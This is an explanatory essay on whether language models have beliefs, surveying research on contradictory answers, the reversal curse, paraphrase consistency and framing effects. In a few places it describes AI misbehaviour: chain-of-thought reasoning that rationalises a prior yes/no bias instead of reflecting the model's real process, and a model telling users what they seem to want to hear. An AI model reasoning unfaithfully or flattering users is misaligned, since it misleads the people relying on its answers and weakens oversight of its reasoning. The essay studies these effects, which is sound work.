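# Do inconsistent answers show that language models lack beliefs?

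## What would inconsistent answers show about whether a language model believes something?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in response. These models answer so many factual questions correctly that people readily say they know or believe things. Some philosophers think this is literally true. Others think it is a figure of speech, and one of their main reasons is that a model sometimes states a fact in answer to one prompt and contradicts it in answer to another.

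In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the right answer is no, and the model answered no in 198 of 200 trials. In separate trials, they asked whether the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River. The right answer is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 trials. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. In the samples they print, the model answered the first question by noting that the places are in different hemispheres. On the second question, it put both places in the right countries but then dismissed "south of" as meaningless for places so far apart.

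It is hard to tell from the model's 198 right answers and 126 wrong ones whether it believes that the salt flat is south of the river.

Conflicts this stark are uncommon. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as conflicting only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards yes or towards no. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave conflicting answers on about 13% of the pairs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended reasoning, did so on two pairs, or 0.04%. These strict criteria exclude milder disagreements.

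### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any prompt, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the example of the prompt "The cat sat on the", where the candidates include "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

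The software usually picks tokens partly by chance, sampling from the probabilities instead of always taking the top token. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable ones. Each token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so an early one affects everything after it. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore end in different answers. Suppose that the 74 runs of the second question that did not end in no all ended in yes. Two runs picked at random would then contradict each other about 47% of the time, with no change in wording. So one yes and one no are weak evidence of anything. The overall rate does need explaining. If the model reliably used the fact, the share of noes would have fallen from nearly 100% to nearly zero when the two names changed places, but it fell only to 63%.

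Developers train language models in two stages, pretraining and posttraining (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). In pretraining, they adjust the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Posttraining uses examples of good conversation and people's rankings of rival responses to turn the base model into an assistant. Either stage could lead a model to give answers that do not match the information it contains. A base model will continue a text with a falsehood if that is more likely to come next, and an assistant's training favours answers that people rate highly. Posttraining cannot be the only source of conflicting pairs, though, because Arcuschin and colleagues found them in 3.25% of cases for a base model, Llama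 3.1 70B, and in 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, its assistant counterpart.

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects others, and they stay the same once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular prompt, and they last only as long as that processing. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that if models have lasting beliefs, the weights store them, while activations would carry a belief in current use. In the river and salt flat case, the weights were the same in all 400 trials, so any information they hold about the two places was there every time. The puzzle is why that information shaped the answer in some trials and not in others.

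### Belief, knowledge and credence

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) stresses that most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can believe something without thinking about it at the time. The thing believed is a proposition, which is the content shared by sentences that mean the same thing, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express one proposition. Rewording matters to the debate because a reworded question concerns the same proposition, and someone who believes it should, other things being equal, answer in the same way.

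Knowledge is at least true belief that is not true by luck. Someone who reads the time off a stopped clock that happens to be right has a true belief but doesn't know the time. On the usual view, which a few philosophers reject, knowing something requires believing it, so a model without beliefs would know nothing. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, chose the word "belief" partly for this reason. A model may contain a great deal of knowledge for its users, as an encyclopedia does, but that doesn't show that the model itself knows any of it.

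Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard way to measure it is with bets. If a ticket pays $1 when the restaurant is open and nothing when it is closed, someone who would pay up to 75 cents for the ticket has a credence of 0.75 that the restaurant is open.

Millière and Buckner report an objection to treating the probabilities of a model's answers as its credences: the probabilities belong to strings of words, credences belong to propositions, and nobody has a satisfactory way to get from one to the other. In the Gemini trials, for example, treating answer frequency as credence would give the model a credence of 0.01 that the river is further south and at most 0.37 that the salt flat is. Barring an exact tie, one of the two must be further south, so these credences should add up to 1, but they add up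 to at most 0.38. Either the model's credences are badly incoherent or answer frequencies don't measure them.

### Three theories of belief

According to representationalism, believing something means having an internal state that stores that content and plays the right causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and then recalls it while watching a video about molluscs. The stored content must also be ready for use in inference and planning. In a language model, a representationalist would look among the weights and activations for a state that carries the information and causes the model's answers. Researchers with access to a model can inspect every number in it, which Goldstein and Levinstein expect to make the question easier for representationalists than for people who judge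 by behaviour.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and (on some versions) feel the way a believer would. On this view, inner workings matter only because they produce those dispositions. An alien who became a tax lawyer and followed American football would believe that a field goal is worth three points, whatever was in his head. A pair of conflicting answers bears directly on whether a model believes something in this sense, because the model has one of the relevant dispositions but lacks another, or has it only weakly.

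According to interpretationism, whose best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has the beliefs that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. For example, if a woman boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls, the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of all these actions. In the Gemini trials, the belief that the salt flat is further south predicts at most 272 of the 400 answers. The rule "always answer no" does better, predicting 324, but it would do badly on most other questions, so an interpretationist would want far more behaviour than this before deciding. How much consistency each theory requires is also disputed.

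### The sceptical argument

The argument from inconsistent answers to the absence of belief goes like this, with p standing for any proposition:

1. A system believes that p only if it uses p stably and generally: across different wordings, in drawing conclusions and in deciding what to do.
2. Language models do not use p stably and generally.
3. So language models do not believe that p.

Every theory above gives premise 1 some support. Content that appears only in response to one wording is not ready for use in inference and planning, and ascribing a belief is pointless if it predicts only a single answer. But stability and generality come in degrees, and the premise doesn't specify how much of each a belief requires. Hase and colleagues warned that a strict standard would rule out much of what people earnestly say they believe. Smolin and Wilder (2026) similarly note in *Beliefs and Behavior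 in Language Models* that people also contradict themselves when the framing of a problem changes, and that their degrees of belief break the rules of probability.

The evidence for premise 2 comes from experiments. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) turned 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and robotics into more than 54,000 questions and put them to nine openly available models. Accuracy on individual questions was often high, but the share of cases in which a model got every version right could be close to zero. The second measure is strict because each case with yes/no questions had at least 54 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time on each version, independently, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases. Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein, who are sympathetic to the idea of machine minds, call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to ascribing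 beliefs and desires to models.

Inconsistent answers about one proposition support a local conclusion, that the model does not believe that proposition. Gemini 2.5 Flash could lack any belief about which of two obscure places is further south and still believe that Argentina is in South America. The global conclusion, that models have no beliefs, requires either inconsistency on every proposition, which the experiments do not show, or a further premise that ties beliefs together. Davidson offered such a premise, that a belief has its particular content only within a rich network of other beliefs. If he was right, enough inconsistency could mean that a model lacks beliefs even about propositions on which its answers are always consistent. Philosophers dispute that view, and a sceptic who relies on it would still have to show that the inconsistency is widespread.

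### Five explanations of a conflicting pair

The sceptic's reading of a conflicting pair has competitors, and two answers alone will rarely decide among them.

A model may give inconsistent answers because it has no beliefs at all. In an essay on the psychology of language models, Bryan Wilder describes the extreme case as a "completely disordered" agent, whose responses to one situation can't be predicted from its responses to another. In The Decoder's article *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares a model to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, and says it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. Inconsistency about even the plainest facts would support this explanation, but the low rates of inconsistency that Arcuschin and colleagues found in the better models count against such widespread disorder. A sceptic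 could reply that a book can be consistent too. Better evidence would then be whether a model can use a fact in tasks unlike anything in its training text.

A model may also have beliefs but none on this matter, and be guessing. It would then lack this particular belief, but that wouldn't show that it lacks beliefs in general. Guesses should either split about evenly over many runs or follow a habit, such as leaning towards "no" whichever place the question names first. A model that lacks a belief might also decline to answer if allowed to. When Arcuschin and colleagues offered "N/A" as a third answer, conflicting answers became slightly less common for most models but did not disappear. That is only modest evidence against guessing, because a model may be bad at recognising when to abstain.

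Poor measurement could produce the same conflict in a model that does have the belief. Kim and colleagues report a legal case in which the model answered yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" It also answered yes to both questions when they named consumer law instead. These four answers look more like a tendency to agree than a view about the case. When the questions about courts included a reason ("based on the user asking how to file the action"), the answers to the plain and negated forms were consistent. Smolin and Wilder build a test for mismeasurement that treats each answer as a noisy reading of one hidden quantity, estimates that quantity from some of a model's answers and checks whether it predicts the others. Accurate predictions would favour mismeasurement as the explanation. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a related possibility,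 that a model's statements depart from its beliefs because it aims to please the user. In that case, its answers should shift with what the user seems to want to hear.

A fourth possibility is a single believer whose beliefs are divided, so that it can use a piece of information to answer some questions but not others. People can sometimes type a door code that they can't recite, and philosophers have developed this idea into a theory of fragmented belief. Divided beliefs should produce a stable pattern, in which each kind of question consistently gets its own answer and that answer carries over into related inferences and choices. Evidence from inside the model could also help. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that Claude uses separate mechanisms to answer that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Arcuschin and colleagues consider something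 like this for their own question pairs, since a change of wording might change which facts a model recalls. They think a prior bias towards yes or no explains more, partly because they could detect some of that bias in the activations before the reasoning began.

Finally, the two answers may come from different agents. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model that writes poetry for a user one day and plays chess in a new conversation the next is in effect two agents, each with its own beliefs and desires. Wilder asks whether a model might be better seen as a platform that can simulate several agents. Answers that agree within a conversation but differ between conversations would support this explanation, especially if conversations that differed on one topic also tended to differ on many others. The Gemini trials cannot test it, because the two questions never appeared in the same conversation.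 But if every new prompt creates a new agent, answers to separate prompts can never count as inconsistent, and ascribing a belief doesn't help predict what the model will answer next.

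## Does a model know a fact it can state in only one direction?

In the river and salt flat trials, outsiders could not tell what the model had learned about either place. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a fact, training a model on it and asking about it in both directions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" can often produce B when given A, but does no better than chance at producing A when given B. They named this failure the reversal curse.

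### Invented composers and real parents

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people with unique descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. In one set of 30 facts, the description always came before the name, and in another 30, the name always came first. A third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be stated in either order. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these texts, meaning they trained the finished model further on this small collection, and tested it with wordings it had not seen.

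For facts that it had learned description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the prompt contained the description. When the prompt contained the name, it gave the right description 0.1% of the time. For facts learned name first, the figures were 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. (The 50% is low partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder to achieve for a description than for a name.)

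A model might fail to say the right name and still give it a higher probability than other names. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct name and to a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, across four sizes of GPT-3. Training on a larger set of 40,000 documents didn't help, and neither did using Llama models. As far as anyone could measure, these models didn't have even a weak or unreliable grasp of the reversed fact.

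The second experiment tested GPT-4 on real people. Asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given the parent from each pair and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs, even though one success in ten attempts counted. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. The usual comparison of 79% with 33% understates the gap, because GPT-4 had named the parent in all 1,573 pairs.

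This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The failure largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 each invented fact in one order, along with three worked examples, and asked for it in the other. The three larger versions of the model scored 100% in both directions, and the smallest scored 100% in one and 96.7% in the other. So these models could reverse a fact they were given in the prompt, but not one they had learned in training.

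Very small models can fail to reverse a fact even when the prompt states it. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes such errors in models the size of GPT-2, on prompts that name a man's son and then ask who the son's father is.

### Why predicting B after A leaves A no likelier after B

The explanation is easiest to see in a model consisting of a single table of numbers. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses models of roughly this kind, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the explanation that fits in a few lines.

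The table has a column for every token the model can read and a row for every token it can write. The "A-to-B" entry, in column A and row B, measures how strongly reading A favours writing B. To predict the token after A, the model raises e to the power of each entry in column A, then divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens, every entry starts at zero, and the training text is "A B".

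1. At the start, every token has a probability of 1/1,000 after A, and also after B.
2. The model reads A and has to predict B. Training reduces the loss, −log p(B given A), which is large while B is improbable.
3. The update raises the A-to-B entry in proportion to 1 − p(B given A), which is 0.999 at first. It lowers every other entry in column A in proportion to that token's current probability, 0.001.
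4. Column B played no part in the prediction, so its entries have no effect on the loss and the update leaves them at zero.
5. After many repetitions, p(B given A) approaches 1. But p(A given B) is still 1/1,000.

In a longer text, training would also change column B, but only to make whatever comes after B more likely. Since A comes before B, this would not make A more likely. This matches the experiment with invented people, where the right name was no more likely than a random one.

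Real models don't have a separate entry for each pair of tokens, so an update for one pair can affect others. Zhu, Huang and colleagues allowed for this by representing tokens as random vectors, and they included many other pairs in both orders so the model could learn the general rule. They proved that, when the vectors have enough dimensions, the reversed prediction for the remaining pair still lags far behind the forward one. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A and not on any later need to predict A from B.

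Training on more text does not solve the problem by itself, because many facts will appear in only one order however large the collection is. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to account for most mentions while most items are rare.

However, a model that reversed every statement would be worse. Zhu, Huang and colleagues note that a symmetric training rule might teach a model to turn "John is tall" into "tall is John". A valid reversal usually has to replace the relation with its inverse, so that "is the mother of" becomes "is the child of". It may also need a uniqueness condition. For example, several bands may have played their first gig at the same club, so knowing that one band did is not enough to tell which band a question about the club refers to. Jeon and colleagues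 therefore restrict the term to questions whose answers follow from the learned fact. The invented descriptions met this condition by design. In the parent test, Berglund and colleagues allowed ten attempts because a model might name a celebrity's sibling, which would also be correct.

### Word order or the meaning of the relation?

A model could fail to infer "B is the son of A" from "A is the father of B" because it hasn't learned how "father" and "son" are related. It could also have learned this but be unable to produce A when given B. Most experiments change both the relation word and the order of the names, so they can't separate these explanations.

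Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested separately whether a model can use the inverse relation and whether it can recall the names in reverse order. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For some families, the text gave both directions of each relation. For the test families, it gave only one, such as "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" uses a relation word that the text never applied to this family, but the answer, B, still comes after A, as it did in training. "Who is the father of B?" uses the familiar word but requires going from B back to A.

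In favourable conditions the models answered more than 95% of the questions of the first kind, but accuracy was far lower whenever the order was reversed. The same gap appeared for friendship, even though friendship is symmetric and so has no separate inverse to learn. The gap nearly disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. This is good evidence that word order causes the gap. However, the models were small and the sentences followed templates, and the researchers did not test the effect of order in models with ordinary pretraining.

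Their results also complicate the idea that a model simply does or doesn't understand a relation. A 12-layer model trained on 2,000 samples could correctly name A's son for the test families, but it scored near zero on the same question about new people introduced in the prompt. With 200,000 samples, the model handled new people in the prompt well, but its accuracy on the stored families fell below 5%, probably because it had too many names to memorise.

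Left-to-right prediction isn't enough to produce the reversal curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, on data in which each person was a single unit rather than a name spelled out in tokens. These models learned to reverse facts they had seen in one order. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98.

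Wang and Sun think the problem is that a model working with names forms one representation of a person when it reads the name and another when it is about to write it, and fails to connect the two. They say this leaves its knowledge "fragmented". If they are right, a model can have information about Mary Stone the wife and about Mary Stone the person in the question without anything that marks them as the same woman.

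### Does training in both directions store one fact or two?

The simplest remedy is to train the model in both directions. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact, and accuracy on reversed questions rose sharply. Changing the training task can also work. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%.

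Such success leaves open whether the model now has a single fact that it can retrieve in either direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated this by looking inside models. They used two training methods that hide some words and make the model restore them. On the invented celebrities, one method brought accuracy on reversed questions to 86.4% and the other to 45.0%, while ordinary training left it near zero. When the researchers never hid the entity that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy dropped to 0% in every dataset where they could run the test, so the model needed practice predicting that entity.

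Coda-Forno and colleagues next compared the model's activations just before it answered the forward question with those just before it answered the reversed one. The activations were far apart, but that alone proves little, because the model is about to write B in one case and A in the other. For a more telling test, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish a fact paired with its own reverse from a fact paired with some other fact. Under one training method the probe could not tell reverses from unrelated facts, and under the other it could not tell them from different facts about the same subject. They conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as two entries, although they concede that a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection.

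Masked diffusion models give a further test because they start with blanks and fill them in any order, instead of writing from left to right. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two such models and three ordinary left-to-right models on facts stated in a single direction. T-REx is a collection of entities, relations and descriptions. In the last column, the models learned facts that led from child to parent, and the question went from parent to child.

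| Model | How it writes | T-REx, trained direction | T-REx, reversed | Parent–child, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | fills in blanks | 92.3% | 81.5% | 43.7% |
| Dream 7B | fills in blanks | 83.0% | 35.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | left to right | 87.3% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | left to right | 89.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | left to right | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The table of numbers from earlier shows why. When training hides A in "A is B", the model has to predict A from B, and the update raises the B-to-A entry used to answer the reversed question. But B is to the right of the blank in training and to its left in the reversed question. Jeon and colleagues proved that, in a one-layer model, the same entry can work in both positions if the model encodes the distance between words in one of the ways now common. With the same data and ten-token sequences, accuracy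 on reversed questions ranged from 11.5% with an older encoding to 99.8% with the best of the newer ones.

Even in a diffusion model, A-to-B and B-to-A are different entries. The model learns both from one sentence because the blank can fall on either side, so its success in both directions is compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' conclusion that there are two entries. However, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that reversal failures persist in diffusion models, and distinguishes whether a fact is available in the model from whether a particular query can reach it.

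A model can also learn to answer some reversed questions without training on reversed facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 100 invented couples. The training data included marriages, such as "The name of Alice's husband is? Bob", and statements that give no information about who is married to whom, such as "The name of Bob is? Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice". The model then correctly answered about 50% of questions like "The wife of Bob is?", compared with roughly none when it was trained on the marriages alone.

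The theory behind this is that training tends to settle on the simplest table that fits the data, where simplicity means a low nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values, which is small when a few patterns account for all the entries). For example, in a table for Alice and Bob alone, the marriage sets the Alice-to-Bob entry to 1, and the identity statements set Alice-to-Alice and Bob-to-Bob to 1. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if the remaining entry, Bob-to-Alice, is 0, and 2 if it is 1, so the simplest table fills in the missing direction. Without the identity statements, the simplest table has zeros everywhere except at Alice-to-Bob, and the model shows the reversal curse.

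The remedy is fragile in practice. Accuracy was near 100% for names of one token but about 10% for names of three. Replacing the statement about Alice's husband with the plainer "The name of Alice is? Alice" did not work at all. Models also learned a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

The experiment shows that the forward facts contain enough information for a model to build the reverse link, since the identity statements could hardly have supplied the name of Bob's wife. But it doesn't show that a model trained only on the marriages already has the link in some hidden form, because the researchers mixed the identity statements into the training, which produced different weights.

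### Newer models, and what reasoning changes

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model was also right more than half the time on each of four questions, two in each direction. A fact that a model can state in only one direction is therefore encoded but not known. Because the paper stipulates this meaning of "known", its classification can't settle whether the model knows the fact in the ordinary sense.

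Among encoded facts, GPT-5 without extended reasoning answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reversed ones correctly. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. GPT-5's nine-point drop is far from the near-total failure on invented people, but it doesn't show that newer models generalise better from one order to the other. A fact from Wikipedia has probably appeared elsewhere in both orders, and Berglund and colleagues expected such repetition to mask the reversal curse. When Jeon and colleagues controlled the training data, Qwen 3.5 still scored between 0% and 3% on reversed questions.

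The gap between direct and reversed questions disappeared when Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers. Reversed questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it, but the result doesn't show that. If the options include Oasis, a model can use what it learned about Oasis to check whether the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, which requires only the trained direction. The result does show that the model can use the stored fact to answer a reversed question, and this matters more for belief than whether it has the association in both directions.

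Letting the model reason before it answered had a similar effect. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from nine points to two. Across the models built for extended reasoning, reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not otherwise recall, and a much smaller share of those they had not encoded. So the models were mostly retrieving facts rather than working them out from others.

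Reasoning could do this by turning a reversed question into a direct one. A model asked about the Boardwalk might list bands from Manchester, and once "Oasis" is in the text, it can recall the fact in the order it appeared in training. This would work only if the question suggested the right candidate, and nothing about *Abyssal Melodies* suggests the name Uriah Hawthorne. Jeon and colleagues argue on similar grounds that reasoning cannot guarantee retrieval, but their figures for Qwen 3.5 don't test this, because they limited answers to 32 tokens, too few for much reasoning.

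### The fact, the relation or the route

Suppose a model says Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but can't say who her son is. We can conclude from this that it doesn't know who Tom Cruise's mother is only if we assume that anyone who knows a fact can answer every question the fact answers. People can't always do that either. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give the example of a forgetful neighbour who can use a piece of information to answer some questions but not others. Berglund and colleagues note that people also find recall harder in one direction than the other, though they knew of no human case as stark as the one they found in models.

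Failing to reverse a fact is not good evidence that a model fails to grasp the relation. GPT-3 reversed the invented facts almost perfectly when they were in its prompt, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues' models could restate a "father" fact as a "son" fact as long as the names stayed in the same order.

Whether a model knows the fact depends on the model. In the leading models, the failure mostly affects one way of recalling it. GPT-5 closes nearly all of the gap if it can reason first, and we don't ordinarily deny that people knew a name because they needed a minute to think of it. The fine-tuned GPT-3 is a harder case. It could name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* in response to wordings it had never seen, so it had more than a memorised sentence. But it couldn't draw one of the simplest inferences from what it had learned, and under premise 1 of the sceptical argument, a believer must use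 a proposition in drawing conclusions.

A dispositionalist can say that this model has some of the dispositions of someone who believes that Hawthorne composed the piece and lacks others, and that no further fact decides the matter. A representationalist has to ask whether a one-way link stores the proposition at all. A printed phone book also has one-way links. It contains the owner of every number, but a reader who has only the number must search it entry by entry. Nobody thinks that the book believes the information it contains. The model would have a stronger claim to belief than the book if there were evidence that it uses the link for something besides filling in the answer, such as rejecting a false claim about who wrote the piece. An interpretationist would want the same evidence, because "it believes that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" so far predicts the model's answers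 no better than "it writes 'Uriah Hawthorne' after descriptions of the piece".

None of this supports the general conclusion that language models have no beliefs. The reversal curse affects what a model stores in its weights from text that states a fact in only one order. If a model can have beliefs about what is in its current prompt, the curse gives no reason to doubt them, because all but the smallest models can use facts in the prompt in both directions.

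## How much do answers change when a question is reworded?

A reworded question has the same answer as the original, while a reversed question requires a different part of the fact from the one the model learned to produce. "Where was Marie Curie born?" and "What was Marie Curie's birthplace?" both have the answer Warsaw, and a person who knows it can normally answer either. So a model whose answer depends on the wording looks less like a believer than one that fails only when the question is reversed. Researchers call this dependence prompt sensitivity, and their estimates of it vary widely, partly because they measure it in different ways.

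### Consistency scores and the sampling baseline

The simplest measure is a consistency score, the share of paraphrase pairs that get the same answer. Suppose a researcher asks about Curie's birthplace in four ways, and the model answers Warsaw three times and Paris once. Three of the six possible pairs match, so the score is 0.5, even though three-quarters of the answers are right. A model that answered Paris all four times would score 1, because the score depends only on whether the answers match.

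Chance also lowers the consistency score. If a model answers yes to a question with a probability of 0.6, however it is worded, the probability that two of its answers differ is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, because either answer could be the yes. Its consistency score would be only 0.52, even though rewording had no effect. To measure the effect of rewording, researchers need to compare it with how often the model's answers differ when they repeat the question word for word.

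The comparison works out neatly. Let p be the probability of yes under one wording and q the probability under another.

1. Answers to the two wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).
2. Repeats of one wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).
3. Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves (p − q)².

If a model answers "yes" to one wording of a yes-or-no question 80% of the time and to another wording 40% of the time, its answers to the two wordings will disagree 56% of the time. Asking the same wording twice would produce disagreement 40% of the time, averaged across the two wordings, so the change of wording accounts for 16 percentage points.

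Many researchers set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks its most probable token. This removes most chance variation, but it can also make a small effect look large. If rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the model switches from always answering yes to always answering no. A flipped answer at temperature zero may therefore mean that the rewording had a large effect, or that the model was already almost undecided.

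### From paraphrased facts to punctuation

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of factual consistency in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They built ParaRel, a collection of 328 phrasings of 38 relations. Each phrasing is a sentence with a gap for the model to fill. Consistency was poor in every model they tested, though it varied greatly between relations.

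The test was lenient in some ways. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that ParaRel measures consistency only on relations with a single correct answer, and that the models choose from a fixed set of candidates. A mismatch therefore can't be explained by both answers being right, or by the model putting the same answer in different words.

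The method doesn't rule out bad paraphrases. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which extends it to other languages, gives "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is originally from [Y]" as an example of two patterns for the same relation. But someone born in Paris to visiting parents and raised in Lyon is not originally from Paris. A model that filled in [Y] differently in the two patterns might be responding to this difference in meaning.

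Other researchers changed only the instructions or the layout of a prompt. If the answers changed then, the case against belief would be stronger, because a shift in meaning couldn't explain the change. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports of this kind, including one by Sclar and colleagues (2023), and adds an example of its own. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, changing the labels on the answer options from letters ("A:") to numbers ("(1)") completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

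### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the marking?

Hua and colleagues suspected that the marking was at fault. On multiple-choice questions, researchers often count the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without reading what it writes. On open questions, they may search the text for an expected string of words. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong because it comes in an unexpected form, and changing the prompt can change the form.

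To test this, they ran seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each set. They marked the answers in the usual rigid ways and again with a second language model, which judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid marking, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order.

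A lenient judge could produce this result by passing every answer, so people checked its marking of 600 answers from each set and mostly agreed with it. For mathematics, the rigid marking used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and it showed as little sensitivity as the judge's marking did. Hua and colleagues make a good case that much of the reported sensitivity to formatting came from the marking.

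Their conclusion that models are robust needs more care, because average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model gets questions 1 to 90 right under one template and questions 11 to 100 right under another, its accuracy is the same both times, but 20 questions have changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In the human check, the model got 27% of the questions right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. The templates also changed the instructions and the answer format but not the task, so a model could pass this test and still fail on paraphrased facts like those in ParaRel.

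### The same odds, worded as a gain or a loss

Some rewordings keep the facts and change the emphasis. "A 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of not succeeding" give the same odds, but people often respond to them differently. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do too. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and consumer rights, such as whether to adopt a treatment. They gave each scenario four probabilities of success and stated each probability as a gain, as a loss or neutrally. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

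Switching between the gain and loss wordings changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini and between 21% and 34% for each of the other six models. Only 0.6% of all cases were reversals between yes and no. Nearly every change was into or out of "uncertain", and at least 92% of the changes made the advice more cautious under the loss wording. Random variation would have shifted the advice in both directions about equally.

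Zhang and colleagues also tested how often answers changed when the same wording was repeated, using three of the models and a smaller set of scenarios. Answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, even at temperature zero, compared with 34.3% for gain and loss wordings. Changing the wording therefore added about 27 percentage points of disagreement, which is a large effect.

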